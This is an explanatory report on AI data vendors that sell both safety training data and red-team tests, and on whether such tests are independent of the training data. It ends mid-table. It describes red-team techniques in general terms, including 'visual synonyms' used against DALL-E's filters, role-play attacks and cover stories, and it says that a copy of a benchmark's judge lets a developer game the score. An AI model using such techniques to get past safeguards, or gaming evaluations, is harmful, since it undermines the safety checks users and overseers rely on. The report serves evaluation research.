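# Data vendors that supply both safety training data and red-team tests for AI models

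## What do data vendors sell to AI developers, and what are safety tests for?

Data vendors are companies that recruit and manage people to write, label or judge examples for AI developers. Two of the best known are Scale AI, founded in 2016, and Surge AI, founded in 2020. Their main customers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Most of what the vendors sell is recorded human judgment, such as a worker's answer to a question, a choice of the better of two answers, or a prompt that got a chatbot to give dangerous advice. Developers train models on some of these records and test models with others.

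A single vendor can sell a wide range of products. According to a 2026 profile by Contrary Research, an investor-run publication, Surge sells datasets for specialist training, answer comparisons with written reasons, scoring rubrics, ready-made datasets, and simulated environments in which AI agents practise tasks. Surge also sells red-team tests, which are attempts to break a model's safety rules, and advice on fixing the problems found.

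### How people's judgments train a model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This makes it fluent and well informed, but it does not make it follow instructions or refuse a request for a bomb recipe. Developers add these behaviours in a later phase, with the help of vendors' workers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this in three steps for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of its model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the work, some through the freelancing site Upwork and some through Scale AI.

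The first was demonstration. A contractor read a prompt and wrote the answer a good assistant would give, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these answers. The training used about 13,000 prompts.

OpenAI next collected preference data, which records which of two or more model answers a person judged better. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. If the better answer in a pair scores r₁ and the worse one r₂, the reward model in effect predicts that a person will prefer the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the better answer leads by one point, and 88%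 when it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

After that, OpenAI no longer needed a person to judge every answer. In the third step, the model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to produce answers that scored higher. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations, since a model optimized too strongly for a reward model's score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-size GPT-3 85% of the time.

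Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure fits a model to the preferences of one particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Members of the group agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Their judgments also depended on OpenAI's instructions. When they were making training data, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness first, even if a user wanted something potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A contractor following these instructions could therefore rate the same answer highly in one phase and poorly in the other.

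### Safety data and red teaming

Safety training data is made in the same way, but with requests that a model should not simply fulfil. Each record pairs a harmful request with the answer that the developer wants. Often that is a refusal, but someone who asks for a quick way to die should get more than a refusal, such as support and the number of a crisis line. In preference form, the worker sees one answer that complies and one that does not, and marks the one that does not comply as better. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes this from rule-violation feedback, in which the worker scores how far an answer breaks a written rule. Software can do some of that scoring. For GPT-4, OpenAI used classifiers built on GPT-4 itself to check answers against rules that people had written.

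Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. It can be manual, with people writing the attacks; automated, with AI models generating them; or mixed, with people writing a first batch and a model generating more from it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that red teamers used "visual synonyms" to get past the image generator DALL-E's filters against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Another team found that GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice.

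Findings like these are qualitative. To compare models, or one model before and after a fix, developers usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer. If red teamers send a model 500 attack prompts and 60 of the answers are harmful, the rate is 12%. If the developer then does a round of safety training and the same 500 prompts draw 10 harmful answers, the rate falls to 2%.

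A model whose attack success rate falls sixfold is not necessarily six times safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for caution in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The rate depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. A crude program that looks for refusal phrases will count an answer as safe if it opens with an apology, even if it goes on to give full instructions. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 tries would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

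Chouldechova and colleagues' main argument is that an attack success rate is an estimate, like the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors run a trial to learn about patients outside it, and the 500 prompts likewise stand in for the attacks the model will face after its public release. If the prompts represent those attacks badly, 2% is accurate for the prompts but a poor guide to how often real attacks will succeed. The paper discusses comparisons between published attack methods, not vendors, but the argument also applies to vendors because whoever writes the prompts chooses the sample.

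### One project from brief to delivery

Complete records of a vendor's work for a developer are hard to find, partly because vendors such as Surge work under confidentiality agreements. The fullest public account of an order for safety prompts is in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which documents a purchase by MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks. MLCommons bought the prompts for a chatbot safety test, also called AILuminate. A developer's private order differs mainly in that the workers may attack the developer's own unreleased model, the kind of work that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

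A buyer of test prompts starts by writing a brief. MLCommons wanted new prompts, spread evenly over 12 categories of hazard and two types of user, a naive one who asks outright and a knowledgeable one who adds a cover story, such as being an AI-safety researcher. MLCommons would own the results. It had more than 25 candidate suppliers, invited six to submit proposals and be interviewed, and hired three, which each wrote roughly a third of the prompts. A developer that orders attacks on its own model must also choose which version to have attacked. Attacks on a version without safeguards show the worst the model can do, while attacks on a version with them show which gaps remain.

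The customer then needs harm guidelines, the written instructions that tell workers what counts as a harmful request or answer. AILuminate's guidelines allow an answer to describe a violent crime but not to enable, encourage or endorse one. For example, a story may include a robber urging on his accomplice, as long as the chatbot doesn't encourage the user to commit a crime. Medical, legal and financial advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, and workers are told not to consider whether the advice is true. An answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug therefore passes in that category, and improves the chatbot's score, if it also tells the user to see a doctor. Ouyang and colleagues first used a looser label, having contractors mark answers as "potentially harmful", but dropped it because it required too much guesswork about how someone might use the answer. They then asked narrower questions,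 such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

Surge draws on more than a million gig workers through its subsidiary Data Annotation, which in August 2026 advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists such as doctors and lawyers. Applicants take tests that mimic the job. The news site Bianet, which interviewed platform workers anonymously in 2026, reported that companies of this kind have an AI avatar interview applicants by video. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used its own screening test to find people who were good at spotting harmful output and sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

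In a red-teaming campaign against a live model, a worker types an attack, reads the reply (some interfaces show several replies side by side), changes the wording and tries again. When an attack works, the worker files the exchange with a category, a severity rating and a note explaining the rating. The AILuminate suppliers had a simpler task, because neither of the benchmark's two user types adapts attacks to the model's replies.

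Working conditions probably matter at this stage, because someone with only a few minutes for each attack has good reason to reuse a kind of attack that worked before. One of Bianet's interviewees, identified as Victoria, recalled that the client on her project cut the time allowed for each task, that she was not paid for tasks that ran over, and that team leaders rarely answered questions about the changing guidelines. This is a single account, and Bianet does not say that her project concerned safety.

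Quality checks take place during or after production. Surge uses hidden quizzes, manual review and software that monitors workers' performance. MLCommons analysed the finished prompts for variety, realism and coverage of the hazards, and 15 volunteers each read 30 to 50 of them to judge whether they sounded like something a real user would write. The volunteers therefore read at most 750 prompts across four languages, while the English sets alone contain 24,000.

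The customer receives a file of labeled records. MLCommons required each supplier to state, for every prompt, which type of user it represented, its original language, and whether a language model had helped to write it. A developer can pair a harmful request from such a file with a refusal to make a training example, or keep the request out of training and use it to test the next version of the model. OpenAI has used the output of red teaming both ways, to fix weaknesses before release and as seed prompts for automated tests that it can rerun on later models.

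### Test sets and the decisions that rest on them

A test set consists of prompts that the developer keeps out of training and uses to measure the model. If a model has only learned to refuse 1,000 particular prompts, a test on those prompts will find 0% harmful responses but won't show how the model responds to others. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against it by splitting their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training data and the test set.

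MLCommons guards its test more closely, since developers have a commercial interest in a good grade. It drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool. Developers can practise on one set, while the other is confidential and decides the grade. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve to rotate in, partly so that it can watch for signs of overfitting. It keeps the details of the software that judges the answers secret, because a developer with a copy could use it to screen its chatbot's replies and earn a perfect score with a model that isn't perfectly safe.

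People base decisions on safety test results. An AILuminate grade, on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, is meant to help a company judge whether a system is ready for deployment. Developers also publish results. OpenAI, for example, has described its red teaming of GPT-4, GPT-4o and other models in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Governments use such tests too. Ghosh and colleagues name policymakers and standards bodies among AILuminate's intended users, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for red teaming. A developer that wants to persuade a regulator that its model is safe enough will want a good result from an outside tester. Ahmad and colleagues say one purpose of using outsiders is to reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

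People who test a model from outside the developer may still have helped produce its training data, though. The contractors who wrote the demonstrations and rankings for InstructGPT also did the main evaluations of the finished model. OpenAI kept the test prompts separate and, as a check, hired a second group of judges who had produced no training data, but it found them through the same vendors. A similar overlap occurs when a developer buys safety training data from a vendor, trains its model, and later buys red-team attacks or a test set from the same vendor. A low attack success rate could then mean that the model has become safe, or that it has learned to handle the sort of attack this vendor's workers tend to write, so the test may not be independent of the training data.

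## Which vendors supply both, and how much of it is public?

At least four data vendors (Scale AI, Surge AI, Appen and Toloka) have advertised both data or services for making a model safer and tests of how the model behaves. It is much harder to find out which developers bought both from the same vendor, and for which models. A vendor's web page shows that a service is for sale, and a customer's endorsement shows that the customer bought something, but often not what. Journalists and investors report some client names and contracts, but confidentiality agreements make these reports hard to check.

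### Scale AI

Scale AI's red team produces attack data for developers and tests their models. Its job advertisement *Strategic Projects Lead, Red Team*, which was online in June 2026, describes a team that works with major developers to "generate adversarial data, run evaluations, and publish benchmarks". Adversarial data consists of attacks on a model, often with the model's replies. The team's subjects include jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules), misuse of AI agents, hacking, weapons of mass destruction, political bias and self-harm. Scale also says the team's work shapes how leading labs train their models.

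The person hired would manage Scale's relationships with several developers and try to turn one-off projects into continuing ones. They would also explain to customers what benchmark results "imply commercially" and help decide how Scale presents its public benchmarks. A developer's account manager could therefore help launch a benchmark that ranks that developer's models.

In the advertisement, Scale names Meta as a company it works closely with, but does not say which services Meta or any other developer buys. A developer could also use adversarial data only for testing, although Scale's remark about training suggests that some developers do train on it. Older customer lists are unreliable because, according to Contrary Research, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale after Meta bought a 49% stake in June 2025.

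Scale AI wrote in *SEAL* (2023), which announced its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, that developers typically set their safety guidelines in-house and that many used Scale's experts to apply them in evaluations. Scale thought that writing guidelines from scratch was slow, that companies might overlook hazards outsiders would have raised, and that small differences between companies' rules made their results inconsistent. The new lab would build tests that many companies could share. It would also develop automated raters, which are programs that judge a model's answers, and Scale planned to train them on data from its own business. A developer could then get attack prompts, human judges and an automated judge from one company.

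The most recent safety test that Scale has described concerns hacking. In November 2026, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, explained how Scale does this work "for frontier labs, enterprises, and public sector clients" and published some results. In September, Scale had sent six models 1,849 prompts, all written by people. The prompts cover eight kinds of attacker capability, such as scouting a target or stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies and counted a violation if a reply served an attack and was specific enough to act on.

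An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, performed worst, producing violations on 44% of the prompts (roughly 810). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts.

For its red-team work, Scale uses a more detailed scoring system than the judge's yes or no. Graders first score the request without seeing the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user only has to choose a target instead of writing the code first. The two scores together set the severity. If a model provides a working vulnerability scanner, Scale rates the finding as medium when the user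 asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a target.

These rules are sensible, but a model trained on data graded by them has been trained on Scale's definition of a violation before it takes Scale's test. Readers of the September results would need to know which of the six models' developers had bought cyber safety data from Scale, and when. I wouldn't attribute a gap as large as the one between 44% and 1% to shared data without evidence. A simpler explanation is that the developers of the best closed models put more work into refusals. The test is also limited because each of its 1,849 prompts is a single message, while Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing a model as attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code.

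### Surge AI

Surge AI's *Products* lists most of the training products that Contrary Research attributes to Surge, along with human evaluation, in which people judge whether an answer makes sense, is useful and is safe. Surge argues there that academic benchmarks are easy to game and that automatic scoring is a flawed substitute for human judgment. *Products* does not list red teaming, but Surge has advertised it elsewhere. For example, Surge describes how its workers attacked a violence detector for the research organisation Redwood Research, which retrained the detector on the tens of thousands of examples they sent back.

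An older page, Surge AI's *Data Labeling for Large Language Models*, lists preference data, human evaluation and "Alignment and Safety" as services, and displays the logos of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Cohere. The logos are evidence that these companies bought something from Surge, but they don't show which service or services each one bought.

Surge AI now openly sells businesses both tests for their AI systems and training data to improve them. Its *Frontier Data for Enterprise* offers to build the test that sets a customer's standard for launch, find out why the customer's system falls short, and produce demonstrations, preference data and practice tasks to improve it. A bank could pay Surge both to write the test that its customer-service agent must pass and to supply the data that helps the agent pass it. That may suit a bank that only wants a better agent, but it is less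 suitable for one that wants to show a regulator that the agent is safe.

Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* also covers both training data and tests, as well as environments. Surge makes these products once and sells them to several customers, and says the experts behind its work for frontier labs built all of them. The catalogue includes coding, office work, chart reading and science, but no safety dataset. Selected labs can train on a full dataset, test the resulting model and pay only if the data "moves the metrics that matter", so Surge's payment depends directly on a test score.

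Surge's public benchmarks rank models from companies that have been its customers, though the benchmarks measure professional skill rather than refusal of harmful requests. One of the latest, *DAYJOB* (2026), is a set of 50 tax assignments. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria tax experts wrote for the task. Three Anthropic models ranked highest, with pass rates of 10.8%, 9.6% and 9.2%. Scores this low give little reason to think that any model was trained on the test, but a developer whose training data came from the same experts could still have a small advantage.

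Surge AI has published one clear example of training and testing a model on its own material. Its *Research* summarises an experiment in which the company trained Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, on 1,465 tasks from GDP.pdf, Surge's benchmark of questions about professional documents. On public GDP.pdf questions kept out of training, the model's pass rate rose from 11.0% to 24.5%. On GDPval, a benchmark with a different format that requires the model to use tools, the share of tasks on which it earned at least 90% of the points rose from 19.5% to 32.7%, so the model had learned something that carried over to other work. However, the two benchmarks use different pass marks, so the figures can't be used to work out how much of the gain on GDP.pdf came from getting used to Surge's style of question. The experiment also measured ability, and a model's refusals may not carry over in the same way.

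### Appen and Toloka

Appen advertises the combination of safety training data and red-team tests most directly. Its *Adversarial Red Teaming Data* offers attack prompts from experts and crowd workers, sets of attacks for fields such as healthcare and finance, and human ratings of how harmful the model's replies are. Appen recommends the ratings as labelled data for safety training. It also says that combining red-team data with its help on regulatory and ethics audits provides both a "safety signal for alignment" and "audit evidence for compliance" in one programme.

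Suppose a developer buys this programme. Appen's workers attack the model and rate its replies, and the developer trains the model on those ratings. Appen's workers then attack the new version, and the developer files the improved result as evidence of compliance. Appen offers to update its prompt libraries as the model changes, which would keep the second round from repeating the first word for word, but the new prompts could still come from the same writers and follow the same list of risks.

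Toloka's *AI Safety & Red Teaming* describes a similar sequence. Toloka's red teamers look for weaknesses in a model. After a risk evaluation, its experts train the model on demonstrations, reduce the model's biases and adjust its guardrails (the filters and rules around it). The company says it can strengthen a model's safety in a few weeks. If a customer also asks Toloka to check the result, Toloka is evaluating its own work.

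Toloka's off-the-shelf business is a clearer example, though it concerns coding. According to Toloka's *Data your model hasn't seen and can't game*, the company licenses the same datasets for evaluation, training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Customers can set the automatic graders "looser for training and stricter for evaluation". One dataset contains 1,300 coding tasks, and Toloka says it uses the same tasks in Toloka Arena, its ranking of models. Toloka says it guards against contamination by never having published the data and by keeping all of Arena's test questions private. This prevents developers from accidentally collecting the tasks from the open web, but it would not by itself stop a paying customer from training on tasks that Toloka later uses to rank the customer's model.

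Other vendors may also sell both safety training data and safety tests. Contrary Research describes Surge's competitors, including Mercor and Turing, as offering broadly similar services, but this second-hand description covers data work in general and does not establish that either company sells both.

### What developers disclose

Developers could settle which vendors supply both training data and red-team tests by naming their suppliers. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asks them to do so for its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they publish about their models. For the December 2025 index, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero on three questions about new human-made data, with each entry marked "Not disclosed". They cover the largest sources of that data, the instructions OpenAI gives those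 sources, and the workers' pay, location and protection. OpenAI earned one point across the 20 questions about data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. Scale AI appears on the form only as the index's own example of a possible source.

The index scores each developer separately, so OpenAI's zeros are not evidence about Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Even a full answer from one of them might not show where its safety data came from, because the index's question covers only the five largest sources by volume, and safety data could be too small a part of the total for its supplier to make the list. The question also covers only data for building the model, so a developer could score the point by naming Surge without revealing who wrote its safety tests.

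OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that its training data includes information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It used the same phrase a year earlier for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). In neither case does it identify who employs the trainers. The table shows how OpenAI and xAI describe the origin of some of their safety test prompts. The last column gives the share of answers that broke the developer's or the benchmark's rules.

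| Model | Test | Origin of the prompts | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Human-sourced jailbreaks | "Human red teaming" | About 0% |
| OpenAI o3 | StrongReject | Academic benchmark | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Production Benchmarks | Hard cases from real use | 4% to 30%, by category |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Multi-turn jailbreaks | "Internal red-teaming exercises" | Worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, on a measure still in development |
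| Grok 4.20 | Refusals, with and without jailbreaks | Internal datasets | 0% to 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | AgentHarm | Published benchmark | 30% |

The word "internal" could mean that employees wrote the attacks, or that OpenAI organised the exercise and brought in contractors, as it did to train InstructGPT. The Production Benchmarks are easier to interpret. Their conversations represent difficult cases from real use, so they reflect the behaviour of users rather than a vendor's red teamers.

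OpenAI discloses more about its tests of dangerous knowledge. It credits SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, with 350 questions on virology, and says it created another set with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. For o3 and o4-mini, it named the outside organisations that tested the models for autonomy, deception and hacking skill, including METR and Apollo Research. It names no outside organisations in its descriptions of the jailbreak tests. OpenAI therefore does not keep all its outside testers confidential, although its contracts with data vendors may require confidentiality.

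xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests a way in which the question of a shared vendor might not arise. xAI says it trained the model to refuse harmful requests on a mix of synthetic data and data from real use, and had the model itself generate some attacks. If no vendor wrote the safety examples, then a vendor's test cannot share its writers with them. xAI also says, though, that its training as a whole drew on third-party data and human reward signals, and it does not name the outside evaluators who red-teamed an early version. A Scale blog post appears among the references, but as the source of a formula for measuring overconfidence, not of attack prompts.

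The gap between Grok's 0% to 2% on xAI's own datasets and its 30% on AgentHarm may not be due only to xAI using its own tests. xAI's datasets contain single requests to a chatbot, while AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud. A model that refuses to talk about a crime may still take steps towards one.

Google tells developers that it keeps the datasets for its own final safety checks under strict management and feeds only "high-level insights" from them back into training. This prevents the model from learning the test prompts, but it doesn't restrict who writes them. Google could follow the rule even if workers from one vendor wrote both the test prompts and the training examples.

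### The closest public case

None of these documents shows that a single vendor supplied both the safety training data for a current model and a safety test of that model whose result the developer published. This may be because such arrangements are rare or because nobody has to disclose them, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which.

The nearest documented case is Surge AI's work on an early version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Surge AI says Anthropic used its platform to collect the human feedback on which it trained its models, after finding other labelling companies inadequate. It also says its workers red-teamed Anthropic's "current safety defenses" to find weaknesses for Anthropic to fix. The account is on Surge AI's blog as "How Anthropic uses Surge AI to Train and Evaluate Claude" and appears to have been first published in March 2023.

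Anthropic staff have confirmed part of this. In the same account, co-founder Jared Kaplan praises Surge for its human feedback and its support of Anthropic's alignment research. In Surge AI's *Stellar Data for the top AI companies in the world*, Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez compares collecting human data through Surge to "launching a job on a cluster", meaning it became as routine as starting a computation. His colleague Sam Bowman recommends the company to researchers who do not want to manage workers themselves. All three endorsements appear on Surge's own site and none mentions red teaming, so Surge is the only source for the claim that it also attacked Claude's defences.

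It is also unclear whether the feedback was safety data. Surge's research page includes a joint paper with Anthropic on Constitutional AI, which trains a model to be harmless using a written list of principles instead of human labels for harmful outputs. Anthropic may therefore have used Surge's workers mainly to make Claude more helpful and relied on AI feedback for much of its harmlessness.

Surge also describes its red teaming of Claude as a search for weaknesses to repair, which differs from a test that produces a score. It calls Claude one of the safest language models in the world, but gives no attack success rate and does not say whether Anthropic ever reported one from Surge's attacks.

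## What does it mean for a test to be independent of the training data?

In its account of its work on Claude, Surge does not say whether the people who attacked the model had also written its training feedback, what rules each group followed, or who judged the results. Knowing all this still would not settle whether the attacks were an independent test, because "independent" can mean at least five things, and a test can be independent in one sense but not another. It can mean that the test and the training data share no prompts, no writers, no harm guidelines or no labellers, or that the tester has no commercial interest in common with whoever supplied the training data.

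### Five kinds of separation

Shared prompts are the easiest overlap to rule out, since software can search for them. In *Diagnose-to-Generate*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to stop drawing malformed hands and limbs. They froze a pool of 585,000 training images before making any evaluation images, then searched for exact copies, near-identical images, and matching prompt text. They warn that these checks "do not imply that the evaluation distribution is unrelated to the training distribution". Two sets can share no items and still come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of examples.

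The same thing can happen with attack prompts. A worker who asks a chatbot to play a retired locksmith explaining a burglary may next ask it to play a retired chemist explaining a poison. A duplicate filter would not match the two prompts, but a model trained to refuse one has already been trained on the trick used in the other. AILuminate's practice prompts and confidential prompts come from one pool, so they also share writers.

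A developer could avoid this by training on the prompts of one AILuminate supplier and testing on those of another. If no freelancer worked for both suppliers, the two sets would share no writers. But both suppliers worked from the same brief, which left out attackers who adapt to the chatbot's replies, so both sets would lack such attacks. Using the same rules for judging answers causes a similar problem. A model trained under AILuminate's lenient rule for medical advice would learn to add a disclaimer to a wrong drug dose, and it would score well for doing so on a test that used the same rule.

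Hiring more people to apply the same guidelines doesn't fix flaws in the guidelines. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed 10 people who had worked on labelling projects. They treat labelling as measurement, in which a team defines a concept, devises a way to measure it, applies that method to each item and checks the results. Harm guidelines contain the definition and the method, so new workers only apply the method again. If they agree with the earlier workers, the guidelines are probably clear enough to apply consistently. But Harvey and colleagues point out that people can also agree because they share a flawed assumption or misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

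OpenAI changed its guidelines between training and testing InstructGPT, but it kept largely the same contractors, and a person will make some mistakes whatever the instructions are. For example, a labeller who doesn't recognise a drug's street name will miss a harmful answer about it under either set of guidelines.

A labeller can also be a program. Li and colleagues trained their image generator with the help of ARGUS, a model that finds deformities in pictures, and also used ARGUS to score the finished generator. The score rose from 62 to 86 out of 100. Because ARGUS had supplied part of the training signal, Li and colleagues did not accept this as proof of improvement and added three other evaluations. A separate deformity detector found 75% of the pictures free of anomalies, up from 42%. The language model GPT-4.1 and a panel of human experts each preferred the new pictures to the old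 ones about 80% of the time. The improvement therefore looks real, although GPT-4.1 was not fully independent because it had helped write the prompts behind the training images.

The second group of judges that OpenAI hired for InstructGPT had labelled no training data, but they came through the same vendors as the labellers who had. A vendor could lose its next order if a test shows that its safety data didn't make a model safer. The vendor can therefore have a reason to want a good result even when none of the judges does.

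A tester with no such interest can still fail the simplest condition. Suppose a university group that sells nothing to developers publishes 500 attack prompts, and a developer trains its model to refuse them. If the group then tests the model on the same 500 prompts, the group's commercial independence does not make the result informative. The five conditions are therefore separate, and meeting one does not make up for failing another.

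### When the same attacks are missing from both sides

All five conditions concern how people made the data. Statisticians use "independent" more narrowly. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain about the "profligate way" in which engineers use the word, and note that only the statistical sense has a formal definition. For a safety test, the statistical question is whether kinds of attack missing from the training data are more likely than other kinds to be missing from the test as well. An attack missing from both is a shared blind spot, so the developer doesn't fix the weakness or find out about it.

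The size of the shared blind spot depends on how much the two gaps overlap. Suppose there are 100 kinds of attack, and the training data and the test each have no examples of 30 of them, not necessarily the same 30. If the gaps are independent, the probability that both miss a given kind is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the gaps have correlation r, the probability is 0.09 + 0.21r, where 0.21 = 0.3 × 0.7 is the variance of an event that happens 30% of the time.

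| Correlation r | Kinds missing from both | Untrained kinds that the test includes | Share of the 70 tested kinds that are untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

The model is equally unsafe in all three rows, because in each one it has had no training on 30 kinds of attack. But its test result improves as r rises, because fewer of those 30 kinds appear in the test. At r = 1, the test contains only kinds of attack the model was trained on, so the developer could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the training had worked against all attacks.

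An independent test is not the best possible one. If r were about −0.43, the formula would give zero, meaning that the test covered every kind of attack missing from the training data. Except by luck, this would require someone to study the training data and aim the test at its gaps, so some contact between the two sides could make a test better.

The formula simplifies by assuming that people can sort attacks into distinct kinds, that all kinds matter equally, and that the gaps are the same size in both datasets. It also treats each kind as either covered or missing, although three weak examples may not be enough to train a model or reveal a weakness. A developer cannot calculate r from its own records, because that would require a list of the attacks missing from both datasets.

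### Why separate teams miss the same things

Hiring a different vendor for the test, with its own writers, guidelines and labellers, may not bring r down to zero. Software engineers once hoped for similar independence from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions at once and takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together on only one input in a million.

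Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that would read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million further tests and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

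The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and all but four of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one university does not explain the result. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times. Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees as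 well as if it is zero. About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained mathematically why this should happen. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input, let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Programs by two programmers chosen at random will both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. Programs by people who never meet will therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely.

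Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Suppose each coin lands tails 40% of the time in one set of conditions and 60% in another, and the two sets are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, even though neither coin affects the other, because both respond to the same conditions.

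The same reasoning applies to attacks. Suppose half of all kinds of attack are fairly obvious and 10% of red teams overlook each of them, while the other half are obscure and 50% of teams overlook each of them. An average team then overlooks 30% of kinds, as in the earlier calculation. Two unconnected teams will both overlook 13% of kinds, compared with 9% if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.19. With a third unconnected team, all three will overlook 6.3% of kinds, compared with 2.7% under independence. The third team helps, but less than the developer might expect, because the kinds that the first two both overlooked are mostly obscure.

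This example also shows why r is a simplification. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture how the chance of a shared failure varies between inputs. Two vendors might have r near zero for ordinary requests about crime and near one for attacks in a language that neither vendor's workers speak. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper on the same theory, calls the model essentially conceptual because its quantities are so hard to estimate.

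The evidence from software has limits when applied to red teaming. Knight and Leveson studied one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of experience outside their degrees, and they caution that the result may not extend to other programs. Proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of making inaccurate statements about it. The 27 programmers shared a specification, much as two vendors might share harm guidelines, but Knight and Leveson did not think it was to blame, because the common faults came from misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic. Red teams may differ more than programmers do, because programmers aim for a definite right answer while red teamers are free to try anything. How much more is unknown. r could be small, but it is probably not zero, since some attacks are plainly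 harder to think of than others.

Separate teams are still worth having. Littlewood and colleagues, who reviewed this research 15 years after the experiment, found clear evidence that several different versions can be expected to be more reliable than one, although engineers disagreed about how much more. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to teams that use different methods, and finds that the difference in methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. By analogy, a developer might gain more from pairing human writers with automated attacks than from hiring a second group of human writers who work the same way.

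Strict separation can also make errors harder to catch. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because the rules needed to keep teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers that help catch errors in the requirements. Similarly, red teamers who aren't allowed to talk to the people who write the harm guidelines can't tell them when the guidelines are wrong.

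### A test with the wrong mix of attacks

Counting the missing kinds of attack does not show how far a test score can be from the truth, because some kinds are more common than others and some succeed more often. Suppose there are only three kinds, A, B and C, and the vendor's workers never write C. The developer trains its model on the vendor's data, then buys a test from the same vendor.

| Kind of attack | Share of real attacks | Share of the vendor's test | Success rate after training |
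|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 2% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 3% |
| C | 30% | 0% | 40% |

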